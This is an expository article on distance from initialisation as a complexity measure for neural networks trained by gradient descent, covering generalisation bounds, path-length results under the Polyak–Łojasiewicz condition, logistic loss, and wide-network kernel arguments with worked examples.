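# Distance from initialisation as a complexity measure for neural networks trained by gradient descent

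## What does distance from initialisation measure?

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and applies a fixed non-linear function to every entry of the result. The most common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The intermediate values a layer computes are its hidden units, and the number of hidden units is the layer's width, $m$. In classification, the last layer outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

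The weights start out random, and gradient descent changes them in steps. At each step it computes how the loss, a smooth measure of error on the $n$ training examples, would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version usually used in practice, does this with a small batch of examples at a time. Users want low error on new data, and low training error is useful only as a means to that. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data.

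Distance from initialisation is the length of the straight line from the point where the weights started, $W_0$, to the point where training left them, $W$:

$$r = \|W - W_0\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (w_i - w_{0,i})^2}$$

For a single weight matrix, the distance from initialisation, $r$, is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the current and initial weights, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a whole network, the sum runs over all the layers. If a network had just two weights and they went from (0.5, −0.2) to (0.8, 0.2), the changes would be 0.3 and 0.4, so $r$ would be 0.5 and $r^2$ would be 0.25. Only the start and end points matter, so a run that moved far away and then returned to its initial weights would have $r = 0$. Some theoretical results involve $r$ and others $r^2$.

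### The random-label puzzle

Interest in $r$ grew out of a failure of parameter counting. Classical statistical learning theory, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out for non-specialists, ties the generalisation gap to the capacity of a class of functions: how rich the class is, and so how well some member of it could fit arbitrary labels. For problems with two labels the standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way:

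$$\mathrm{VC}(F) = \max\{k : \text{some } x_1,\dots,x_k \text{ receive all } 2^k \text{ labellings from functions in } F\}$$

Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least its number of parameters, $p$. Nagarajan (2021) explains in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* that the matching bound on the gap is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$. This bound is vacuous once $p$ exceeds $n$, because an error rate can never be above 1 anyway. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images, a network needs only 72 hidden units in its first layer to reach that point, according to Dziugaite and Roy (2017) in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*.

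*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that makes it hard to believe the bound is merely loose. They trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same architecture again with the same settings. Both runs reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On test images, the first network scored 85.75% and the second 9.78%, which is about chance. When they corrupted only a fraction of the labels, test error rose steadily with that fraction, while training error stayed at zero.

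Zhang and colleagues' network has 33 parameters per image, so $\sqrt{p/n}$ is 5.7. A far smaller network is enough in principle, because they also constructed a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights that fits any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the first network.

So the parameter count is identical in two runs whose generalisation gaps are 14 and 90 percentage points. It can also rise while test error falls. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, found that test error kept falling as they enlarged networks well past the size needed for interpolation, meaning an exact fit to the training data. The difference between the true-label run and the random-label run must lie in the weights that training reached.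 The distance $r$ is one of the simplest properties of those weights, and it does vary with the labels. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured larger distances when the labels were noisier.

### Bounding a whole class at once

If a function is fixed before anyone sees the data, its training error is an average over $n$ independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the gap between its training error and its expected error by $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. At $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.6 of a percentage point. This bound does not apply to a trained network, because training selected the network using the same examples on which its training error is computed.

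Uniform convergence gets round the problem by covering every function in a class $F$ at once:

$$\Pr_S\big[\text{for all } f \in F:\ \text{test error}(f) - \text{training error}(f) \le \varepsilon(n,\delta)\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

where $S$ is the random training sample. Whichever member of $F$ comes out of training, the guarantee holds for it. The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on the capacity of $F$, and the usual measure of capacity in this literature is Rademacher complexity, the average degree to which the best function in the class can match random signs on the training inputs:

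$$\hat{R}_S(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A class with one member has complexity 0, since the signs average out. A class of $\pm 1$-valued functions that can reproduce every sign pattern has complexity 1. For classifiers with such outputs, a standard theorem bounds the gap by $\hat{R}_S(F) + 3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ for all members simultaneously.

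The definition closely matches the random-label experiment, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out. A class of networks that can fit random labels has a complexity near 1, which makes the bound vacuous again. The theorem is therefore no use for the class of everything the architecture can express, but it could still apply to a smaller class, provided that training on real data nearly always ends inside that class.

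### Why the size of the weights fails

An obvious smaller class is the set of networks with small weights. This works well for linear classifiers, where there are bounds on the generalisation gap of order $\|w\|/\sqrt{n}$ that do not depend on the number of parameters. But a linear classifier can start training at $w = 0$, in which case $\|w\|$ is also its distance from initialisation. A deep ReLU network cannot be trained from zero, because all its hidden units would output zero and the gradient with respect to every weight matrix would vanish. It has to start from random weights, which already have a nonzero norm.

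Suppose a square layer with $m$ inputs and $m$ units starts with a weight matrix $W_0$ whose entries are drawn independently with mean zero and variance $1/m$. This is Xavier initialisation, a common scheme that keeps signals at roughly the same size from layer to layer. The squares of the $m^2$ entries average about $1/m$, so they sum to about $m$, and the Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt{m}$. The spectral norm, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector, stays close to 2 however wide the layer is. Now suppose that training moves the weights a distance of 3, roughly at right angles to $W_0$, as a displacement unrelated to the random start would be.

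| | $m$ = 1,024 | $m$ = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of $W_0$ | 32 | 64 |
| Spectral norm of $W_0$ | 2 | 2 |
| Frobenius norm of $W$ after training | 32.14 | 64.07 |
| Distance from initialisation | 3 | 3 |
| Distance between two independent starts | 45 | 91 |

Training has changed the first layer's distance from zero by less than half a per cent, but the displacement of 3 is the whole change that training made. This displacement can also have a large effect on the output. The random matrix $W_0$ leaves the length of a typical input vector about the same, and at most doubles the length of any input. If the displacement acts along a single direction, it maps a vector in that direction to one three times as long, so for some inputs it has a larger effect than $W_0$.

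Nagarajan and Kolter made the general point in a proposition about untrained networks. They considered a randomly initialised network with $L$ weight matrices and width $m$ throughout. The hypothesis class contains only this network, so by Hoeffding's inequality the generalisation gap is $\tilde{O}(1/\sqrt{n})$ at any width (the tilde hides logarithmic factors). But the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, which had been proposed as a capacity measure, grows as $m^{L-2}$, because each of the $L-2$ square matrices in the middle contributes a factor of about $m$. With five matrices, going from width 1,024 to 4,096 multiplies the product by 64.

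The proposition establishes that the norm measured from zero has a large component that does not depend on the data. An untrained network is an odd test case, since its generalisation gap is small only because its predictions are no better than chance, and a bound that grows with width can still be true. But the same component is also present after training. In the two-layer networks that Neyshabur and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer eventually rose with width, which they attributed to the initialisation, while the distance from initialisation fell.

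The spectral norm doesn't have this fault, since its random part stays near 2. But a limit on $r$ also limits the spectral norm, because by the triangle inequality the trained layer's spectral norm is at most about $2 + r$. A small spectral norm doesn't guarantee a small $r$, since a displacement with a spectral norm of 3 can have a Frobenius length of up to $3\sqrt{m}$, which is 96 at width 1,024. Knowing that $r$ is small is therefore more informative, and Nagarajan and Kolter argued for studying it for that reason.

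Using the distance from initialisation instead of the ordinary norm makes little difference in the output layer, where the initial norm does not grow with width. Neyshabur and colleagues found that the two quantities are close there, and their bound uses the distance for the hidden layer and the ordinary norm for the output layer. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) does the same.

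### Capacity relative to one starting point

The last row of the table suggests measuring distance from the starting point instead of from zero. At width 1,024, two independent initialisations lie about 45 apart, and each lies about 32 from zero. Any ball around zero large enough to contain them also contains a huge range of networks that no single run comes near. A ball of radius 3 around one initialisation contains the trained network from that run and excludes the other initialisations.

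Nagarajan and Kolter built this into their definition of effective capacity. Fix the architecture, the data distribution, the training algorithm and one particular draw of $W_0$. Write $A(S, W_0)$ for the weights that the algorithm reaches when it starts at $W_0$ and trains to zero loss on a sample $S$ of $n$ examples. The effective capacity is then a set of weights $H$ with

$$\Pr_S\big[A(S, W_0) \in H\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

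The probability is over datasets only, with the initialisation $W_0$ held fixed. This is valid because $W_0$ is drawn before the data are seen, so a class defined around it can be treated as fixed in advance. If the Rademacher complexity of such a class does not depend on width, then neither does the bound on the generalisation gap given by uniform convergence.

The simplest candidate for $H$ is the ball of all weights within distance $r$ of $W_0$, and the distance measures complexity only through this ball. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to much recent work on this point. The classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class, and no theorem connects it to the low norm of an individual model, even if that norm is called "simple". The objection applies to measuring $r$ alone, but not if the capacity of the ball is also bounded. Because the radius is known only after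 training, the usual remedy is to prove the bound beforehand for a whole list of radii and divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among them, which makes each bound slightly looser.

Dziugaite and Roy were the first to measure distance from the initialisation, in a bound for networks with randomly perturbed weights. They did so because of symmetry. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different point in weight space but the same function, so a layer of width $m$ has $m!$ equivalent arrangements. The random initialisation picks one of these arrangements, and if SGD does not undo that choice, $W_0$ is a better reference point than zero, which favours none of them. Dziugaite and Roy reported much better bounds after replacing zero with $W_0$.

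It is less clear whether plain Euclidean distance is the right measure. Lei and Xie start from the same observation, that trained networks often lie much closer to $W_0$ than to zero, but they say that bounds using the Frobenius distance are often vacuous in practice. They instead multiply the distance each hidden unit's incoming weights moved by the size of its outgoing weights, then sum over the units, so movement in a unit with little influence on the output adds little to the total.

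With either measure of distance, the argument requires that training end inside a ball around the initialisation and that this ball have small capacity. Nagarajan and Kolter supported the first condition with measurements but had no explanation for it. They proved the second only for networks without non-linear functions between layers.

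## Why does gradient descent stop near its starting point?

The gradient has no component in any direction where a small change in the weights leaves the outputs on the training inputs unchanged, because such a change also leaves the loss unchanged. With squared loss, the gradient also shrinks to zero as the errors do. For a linear model, these two properties determine exactly where gradient descent stops.

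### Linear models reach the nearest exact fit

Suppose a model predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ training inputs, $y$ the vector of their labels, and $e = y - Xw$ the residual, the vector of remaining errors. The loss is $\mathcal{L}(w) = \tfrac12\|e\|^2$, and a gradient step of size $\eta$ is

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \eta X^\top e_k$$

The vector $X^\top e_k$ is the sum of the inputs weighted by the errors. Every update is therefore a linear combination of the inputs, and so is the total displacement $w_k - w_0$.

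Assume that the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples. Substituting the update into the definition of the residual gives $e_{k+1} = (I - \eta XX^\top)e_k$, so for $\eta \le 1/\|X\|^2$ the residual shrinks to zero geometrically. Gradient descent therefore converges to an exact fit $\hat w$, with $\hat w - w_0 = X^\top a$ for some vector $a$.

If there are more weights than examples, infinitely many other weight vectors fit the data exactly. Let $v$ be any of them. Then $X(v - \hat w) = y - y = 0$, so $v - \hat w$ is at right angles to every input, and therefore to $\hat w - w_0$, which is a combination of inputs. By Pythagoras,

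$$\|v - w_0\|^2 = \|\hat w - w_0\|^2 + \|v - \hat w\|^2$$

No exact fit is closer to the start than $\hat w$. To find the distance, multiply $\hat w - w_0 = X^\top a$ by $X$. The left side becomes the initial residual $e_0$, and the right side becomes $Ga$, where $G = XX^\top$ is the Gram matrix, the $n$ by $n$ matrix of inner products between the inputs. So $a = G^{-1}e_0$, and

$$r^2 = \|X^\top a\|^2 = a^\top G a = e_0^\top G^{-1} e_0$$

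With a single example $x = (3, 4)$, $y = 10$ and a starting point of $(1, 0)$, the initial prediction is 3, so the residual is 7, and $G$ is the single number $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. Gradient descent ends at $(1,0) + \tfrac{7}{25}(3,4) = (1.84, 1.12)$, which predicts exactly 10. Its squared distance from the start is $49/25 = 1.96$, so the distance is 1.4. The point $(2, 1)$ also fits exactly, but its squared distance from the start is 2. By Pythagoras' theorem, the extra 0.04 is the squared distance between the two solutions.

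The number of weights does not appear in the formula for $r^2$. If we replace each input with $c$ copies of itself, placed end to end and divided by $\sqrt c$, $G$ does not change, because the inner product of two new inputs is the sum of $c$ terms, each $1/c$ times the old inner product. If the starting weights are also $c$ copies of the old ones divided by $\sqrt c$, the initial output and $e_0$ stay the same, so the distance is the same for every $c$. With $c = 100$, the example has 200 weights instead of two, and each moves by 0.084 or 0.112, a tenth as much as before. The squared changes still sum to 1.96. Without the division of the inputs by $\sqrt c$, the entries of $G$ would be 100 times larger and the distance would fall to 0.14 for the same $e_0$, so the result depends on how the inputs are scaled as copies are added.

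The size of the starting weights doesn't matter either. Adding a large multiple of $(4, -3)$ to the start changes neither the initial prediction nor the distance moved, because $(4, -3)$ is at right angles to the input. It does increase the norm measured from zero, which is the linear version of the earlier problem with such norms.

### A bound that grows with training time

In a neural network the outputs are not linear in the weights, and the set of exact fits is curved, so the Pythagoras argument fails. A weaker bound needs only a smooth loss. Suppose that the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ changes by at most $H$ times the distance moved. A standard consequence is that a step of size $\eta \le 1/H$ lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2$. The step itself has length $\eta\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|$, so

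$$\|w_{k+1} - w_k\|^2 = \eta^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(w_k)\|^2 \le 2\eta\,\big[\mathcal{L}(w_k) - \mathcal{L}(w_{k+1})\big]$$

Summing over $k$ steps, the right side collapses to $2\eta$ times the total fall in loss. The distance from start to finish is at most the sum of the step lengths, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the square of a sum of $k$ terms is at most $k$ times the sum of their squares. Therefore

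$$\|w_k - w_0\|^2 \le 2\eta k\,\big[\mathcal{L}(w_0) - \mathcal{L}(w_k)\big]$$

The product $\eta k$ acts as the training time. The bound doesn't require convexity, an exact fit or any particular number of weights, but it keeps growing after the weights have stopped moving. In the one-example problem, the initial loss is 24.5, and with $\eta = 0.02$ each step halves the residual. After 10 steps the squared distance is within 0.004 of its limit of 1.96, while the bound is 9.8 and grows to 98 after 100 steps.

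*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form for deep ReLU networks with squared loss. The squared distance after $k$ steps is at most $4\eta k$. The smoothness argument does not apply directly because ReLU has a kink at zero. Instead, the paper shows that a wide enough network is almost linear in its weights near the start, so each step adds at most $4\eta$ to the squared distance. The initial loss in this set-up is at most ½, so the general formula would have given $\eta k$, and the ReLU bound is only four times as large. The width requirement is much more restrictive, since it grows with the seventh power of the training time.

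Their bound has the advantage of requiring no assumption about the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, the $n$ by $n$ matrix of inner products between the weight gradients of the outputs at pairs of training inputs. This matrix takes the place of $G$ in a nonlinear model. Zhou and colleagues note that its smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as the training set grows, which weakens any bound that divides by that eigenvalue.

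### Removing the dependence on time

The time-dependent bound allows for the possibility that the gradient becomes small while the loss is still large, so that the weights drift for a long time without much progress. A lower bound on the gradient rules this out. Suppose that the minimum loss is zero and that for some $\mu > 0$

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\mathcal{L}(w)$$

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. According to *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow* (Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas, 2019), Polyak introduced it in 1963 to prove that gradient descent converges geometrically. It is weaker than strong convexity, and some non-convex functions satisfy it. In the one-example problem, the squared gradient is 25 times the squared residual, or 50 times the loss, so $\mu = 25$.

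The way to use the condition is to follow the square root of the loss. For any $a \ge b \ge 0$ with $a > 0$, $\sqrt a - \sqrt b \ge (a-b)/(2\sqrt a)$. Combining this with the guaranteed fall in loss per step gives

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(w_k)} - \sqrt{\mathcal{L}(w_{k+1})} \ge \frac{\eta\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(w_k)\|^2}{4\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(w_k)}} \ge \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{8}}\;\eta\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(w_k)\|$$

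The last factor is the length of the step. So every unit of distance travelled costs at least $\sqrt{\mu/8}$ of the root of the loss, and only $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(w_0)}$ is available. The whole path, however many steps it has, is no longer than

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\,\mathcal{L}(w_0)}{\mu}}$$

In the example, the bound is 2.8, twice the true distance of 1.4. As the step size goes to zero, the 8 in the bound becomes a 2, and the bound equals the true distance.

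Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, proved this bound assuming the condition only inside a ball around $w_0$ whose radius is the bound itself. The proof avoids circularity by induction on the steps. If the weights have stayed in the ball so far, the inequality applies to every step taken, so the remaining loss is too small for the next step to take them outside it.

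A short path can end at a minimum that isn't the nearest one. Gupta and colleagues proved that the path's length is at most of order $\sqrt\kappa$ times the distance to the nearest minimiser, where $\kappa = H/\mu$ is the condition number. This improves on the factor of order $\kappa$ from Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. For quadratic losses the factor drops to order $\sqrt{\log\kappa}$. In high dimensions, though, it is at least of order $\kappa^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, for some losses that satisfy the condition. When $\kappa = 10{,}000$, $\sqrt\kappa$ is 100, $\sqrt{\log\kappa}$ is about 3 and $\kappa^{1/4}$ is 10.

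### The Jacobian theorem

For squared loss, $\mu$ can be obtained from the Jacobian $J(w)$, the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the $n$ training inputs with respect to the weights. If $f(w)$ is the vector of these outputs, then $e = y - f(w)$ and the gradient of the loss is $-J^\top e$. If the smallest singular value of $J$ is at least $\alpha$, then $\|J^\top e\| \ge \alpha\|e\|$, which is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with $\mu = \alpha^2$. A positive $\alpha$ means that small weight changes can move the $n$ outputs in any combination, which again requires at least $n$ weights.

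Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's main theorem makes two assumptions about the ball of radius $4\|e_0\|/\alpha$ around the start:

- All the singular values of $J$ lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
- The Jacobians at any two points of the ball differ by at most $\alpha^2/(2\beta)$ in spectral norm. (Alternatively, the Jacobian may change at a limited rate with distance, but the steps may then have to be smaller.)

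With a step size of at most $1/(2\beta^2)$, the following holds after every step $k$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\,\|w_k - w_0\| + \|e_k\| \le \|e_0\|$$

The squared misfit $\|e_k\|^2$ is also multiplied by at most $1 - \eta\alpha^2/2$ at each step, so the model converges to an exact fit of the data. The distance from initialisation and the length of the entire path are both at most $4\|e_0\|/\alpha$.

The proof rests on a potential function, a quantity that combines misfit and distance travelled and never increases:

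$$V_k = \|e_k\| + \zeta\sum_{j<k}\|w_{j+1} - w_j\|$$

When the steps are very small, the weights move at speed $\|J^\top e\|$ and the misfit falls at rate $\|J^\top e\|^2/\|e\|$. The misfit therefore falls by $\|J^\top e\|/\|e\|$ per unit of distance, and this ratio always lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\zeta = \alpha$, the potential $V$ can't rise, because each unit of distance adds $\alpha$ to its second term and removes at least $\alpha$ from its first. Since $V$ starts at $\|e_0\|$, the path is at most $\|e_0\|/\alpha$ long. With larger steps, the Jacobian changes during each step and the step can overshoot, so the theorem uses $\zeta = \alpha/4$.

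A lower bound on the distance also holds for any training method. If moving the weights by one unit changes the outputs by at most $\beta$, then removing a misfit of $\|e_0\|$ requires moving them at least $\|e_0\|/\beta$. The nearest exact fit is therefore at least that far from the start. Combined with the upper bound, this means gradient descent ends at most $4\beta/\alpha$ times as far from the start as the nearest exact fit. The factor approaches $\beta/\alpha$ as the step size shrinks.

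The factor $\beta/\alpha$ can be large, and some of the range it covers reflects real variation in how far gradient descent moves. Take a linear model with two inputs, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$, so that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$. If the first prediction is already right and the second is off by 7, gradient descent moves a distance of $7/5 = 1.4$, the lower limit. If the second is right and the first is off by 7, it moves 7, the upper limit. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi used linear examples like these to show that neither limit can be improved in general. But in both cases gradient descent reaches the nearest exact fit, because the model is linear. So $\beta/\alpha$ limits how much farther away than the nearest solution gradient descent can end up, but the actual gap may be much smaller.

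The theorem's usefulness depends on whether $\alpha$ stays away from zero throughout the ball. It does, for example, in a model that outputs $\phi(w\cdot x)$, where the slope of $\phi$ lies between two positive constants. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that gradient descent on this model reaches the exact fit nearest its starting point, as in the linear case. This is because the gradient is still a combination of the inputs and, since $\phi$ is invertible, the exact fits still satisfy linear equations.

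Their result for neural networks covers those with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, at any width and from any starting point. It requires a strictly increasing activation function, which excludes ReLU, and no more training examples than input dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the result would cover at most 784 of the tens of thousands of training images. They acknowledge a huge gap between this requirement and practice, where having more weights than examples seems to be enough. Very wide networks also meet the assumptions, in their case because the Jacobian hardly changes over the distance the weights need to move.

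Outside these cases there may be no single $\mu$ for the whole region that training visits. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, notes that guarantees that keep the weights near the start typically rely on very large widths and small learning rates. For a broad family of architectures that includes transformers, Wang proves convergence to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The proof uses an inequality of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz type whose constant depends on the current weights. Because this constant varies, it can't simply replace $\mu$ in the formula $\sqrt{8\mathcal{L}(w_0)/\mu}$, so convergence alone does not imply a short path.

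### Stochastic gradient descent

A single SGD step may raise the total loss, so the potential function above no longer has to fall. But in a linear model each step is still a linear combination of inputs, so if SGD converges to an exact fit, that fit is the one nearest the initialisation, by the Pythagoras argument.

For nonlinear models, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved a probabilistic version for SGD with one random example per step. It requires the singular values of the Jacobian to lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in a ball of radius $\nu\|e_0\|/\alpha$, for some $\nu \ge 3$, along with the same kind of limit on how the Jacobian varies and a suitable step size. If the model has $p$ weights, then with probability at least

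$$1 - \frac{4}{\nu}\left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/p}$$

On runs where SGD never leaves the ball, the expected squared misfit shrinks geometrically. When $p$ is large, the last factor in the probability bound is practically 1, so with $\nu = 40$ SGD stays in the ball with a probability of about 90%. The ball for $\nu = 40$ has ten times the radius of the one for full gradient descent. For $\nu \le 4$, the bound gives no guarantee.

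SGD can settle down partly because its noise disappears at an exact fit. The gradient from each example is proportional to the error on that example, so once every error is zero, no example moves the weights. Controlling the noise before then is the harder part of the proof. Earlier proofs did this with very small learning rates. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi instead followed the average distance to several points around the start, which allowed steps large enough for $n$ of them to make about as much progress as one full gradient step, apart from a factor that depends on $\beta/\alpha$.

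### Logistic loss has no exact fit to reach

All the time-free bounds assume a minimum at a finite distance. Classifiers usually train with logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy, which may have no such minimum. With labels of $\pm1$, the logistic loss on an example is $\ln(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, which is positive for every $w$. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some $w$ classifies every training example correctly, then scaling up that $w$ brings the loss as close to zero as desired, so no finite $w$ minimises it.

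The rate of growth is easy to work out for one example. Take $x = (3,4)$ again, with the label $+1$ and the start $(1,0)$, and write $z = w\cdot x$ for the score. With very small steps and training time $t = \eta k$, the score grows at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{25}{1 + e^{z}}$$

Once $z$ is large, it grows at a rate of about $25e^{-z}$, so $z \approx \ln(25t)$. The weights move along $x$, which has length 5, so their distance from initialisation is $(z - 3)/5$ and grows like $(\ln t)/5$.

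| Training time $t$ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance with squared loss and $y = 10$ | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Distance with logistic loss | 0.16 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 2.81 |
| Time-dependent bound for logistic loss | 0.23 | 3.1 | 31 | 312 |

Under logistic loss, each hundredfold increase in training time adds 0.92 to the distance. The time-dependent bound still holds, because it doesn't require the loss to have a minimum, but it grows as $\sqrt t$ and soon becomes very loose. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition fails because the squared gradient is about 25 times the square of the loss late in training. The ratio of the squared gradient to the loss therefore goes to zero, and no positive $\mu$ satisfies the condition.

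Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed linear classifiers on any separable dataset. The weights again grow without limit, about as $\log t$, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, which separates the two classes with the widest possible gap. This convergence is very slow. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that with a fixed step size the margin approaches its maximum only at a rate of $1/\log t$.

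With squared loss, a linear model ends at the exact fit nearest to $w_0$, so different starts generally lead to different solutions. With logistic loss, the limiting direction is the same from every start, because the displacement keeps growing and $w_0$ eventually becomes negligible by comparison. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a 2022 survey, therefore uses the margin to explain good test performance under logistic loss, applying standard bounds for classifiers that separate the training data widely.

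For networks trained with cross-entropy, the measured distance from initialisation therefore depends on when training stopped. Nagarajan and Kolter define effective capacity for training that reaches zero loss. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so any experiment with it needs a stopping rule, such as a fixed small value of the loss. The distance grows logarithmically, which is slow enough that the weights can still be close to their starting point when training stops. For deep ReLU classifiers, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) proves that the weights stay close for a limited number of steps if the network is wide enough. The proof measures progress against a comparator, which is a fixed set of low-error weights near the initialisation.

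## How does the movement change as a network gets wider?

In a suitably scaled linear model, the distance gradient descent travels doesn't depend on the number of weights. Something similar holds for very wide two-layer networks. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, analysed the network

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x)$$

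where $\phi$ is ReLU and each output weight $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Training changes only the hidden units' weight vectors $w_j$, whose entries start as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\tau$. The inputs have length 1, the labels have bounded size, and the loss is squared error. A sum of $m$ terms with random signs grows like $\sqrt m$, so the factor $1/\sqrt m$ keeps the starting outputs about the same size at every width.

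Hidden unit $j$ is active on an input $x$ if $w_j\cdot x$ is positive. An active unit's gradient is $a_jx/\sqrt m$, and an inactive unit's is zero. So the entry of the tangent kernel $H$ for two training inputs is their inner product times the fraction of units active on both. In the limit of infinite width, this fraction is $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. Du and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel's smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_0$, is positive if no two training inputs are parallel.

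### Why the kernel stays almost fixed

The weights affect $H$ only through which units are active. The proof shows that few units ever switch on or off. With high probability, the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ starts at $\tfrac34\lambda_0$ or more. Suppose it has stayed above $\lambda_0/2$ so far and the steps are very small.

1. The residual $e$ changes at the rate $-He$. Its length therefore falls at least as fast as $\exp(-\lambda_0t/2)$.
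2. Each example pulls on a unit with a force of at most $|e_i|/\sqrt m$, so each unit moves at a speed of at most $\sqrt{n/m}\,\|e\|$. Adding this up over all future time gives a distance of at most $2\sqrt n\,\|e_0\|/(\sqrt m\,\lambda_0)$.
3. A unit that has moved by at most $R$ can only have switched on input $x_i$ if $|w_j\cdot x_i|$ was at most $R$ at the start. The starting value is normal with standard deviation $\tau$, so this has a probability of at most $0.8R/\tau$.
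4. An entry of $H$ changes by at most the fraction of units that switched on either of its two inputs. Over all $n^2$ entries, the change in $H$ is at most of order $n^2R/(\tau\delta)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
5. If this change is less than $\lambda_0/4$, the smallest eigenvalue is still above $\lambda_0/2$, and the error keeps shrinking as in step 1.

As with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz bound, the argument is not circular, because the weights never leave the region where its assumptions hold. This requires the distance in step 2 to be smaller than the $R$ that step 5 allows.

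For gradient descent with ordinary steps, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give the bound for every unit $j$ and step $k$ as

$$\|w_j(k)-w_j(0)\| \le \frac{4\sqrt n\,\|e_0\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0}$$

The constant is 4 instead of 2 because the proof uses a guaranteed rate of decrease only half as fast. They state the width requirement as

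$$m \ge C\,\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\tau^2\,\delta^3}$$

for some constant $C$, with a step size of at most order $\lambda_0/n^2$. The sixth power comes from combining the steps. The kernel tolerates a movement of order $\tau\delta\lambda_0/n^2$, while the units move by up to order $n/(\sqrt{m\delta}\,\lambda_0)$, because $\|e_0\|$ is of order $\sqrt{n/\delta}$. So $\sqrt m$ has to grow like $n^3$.

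With 100 training inputs at right angles to one another, $H$ is close to half the identity matrix, $\lambda_0 = \tfrac12$, and $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ is already $1.6\times10^{13}$ units. Du and colleagues saw the pattern at far smaller widths. When they trained networks on 1,000 random points, the largest movement of any unit and the share of activations that switched both fell as width increased.

### Lowering the width requirement

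Most of this width is used to keep the units near their starting points. Du and colleagues' proof needs only about $n^2/\lambda_0^2$ units, up to a logarithmic factor, to make the initial kernel close to its limit. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021), which considers training both layers, likewise has two separate width conditions, one for the random starting matrices and one for keeping gradient descent near its starting point.

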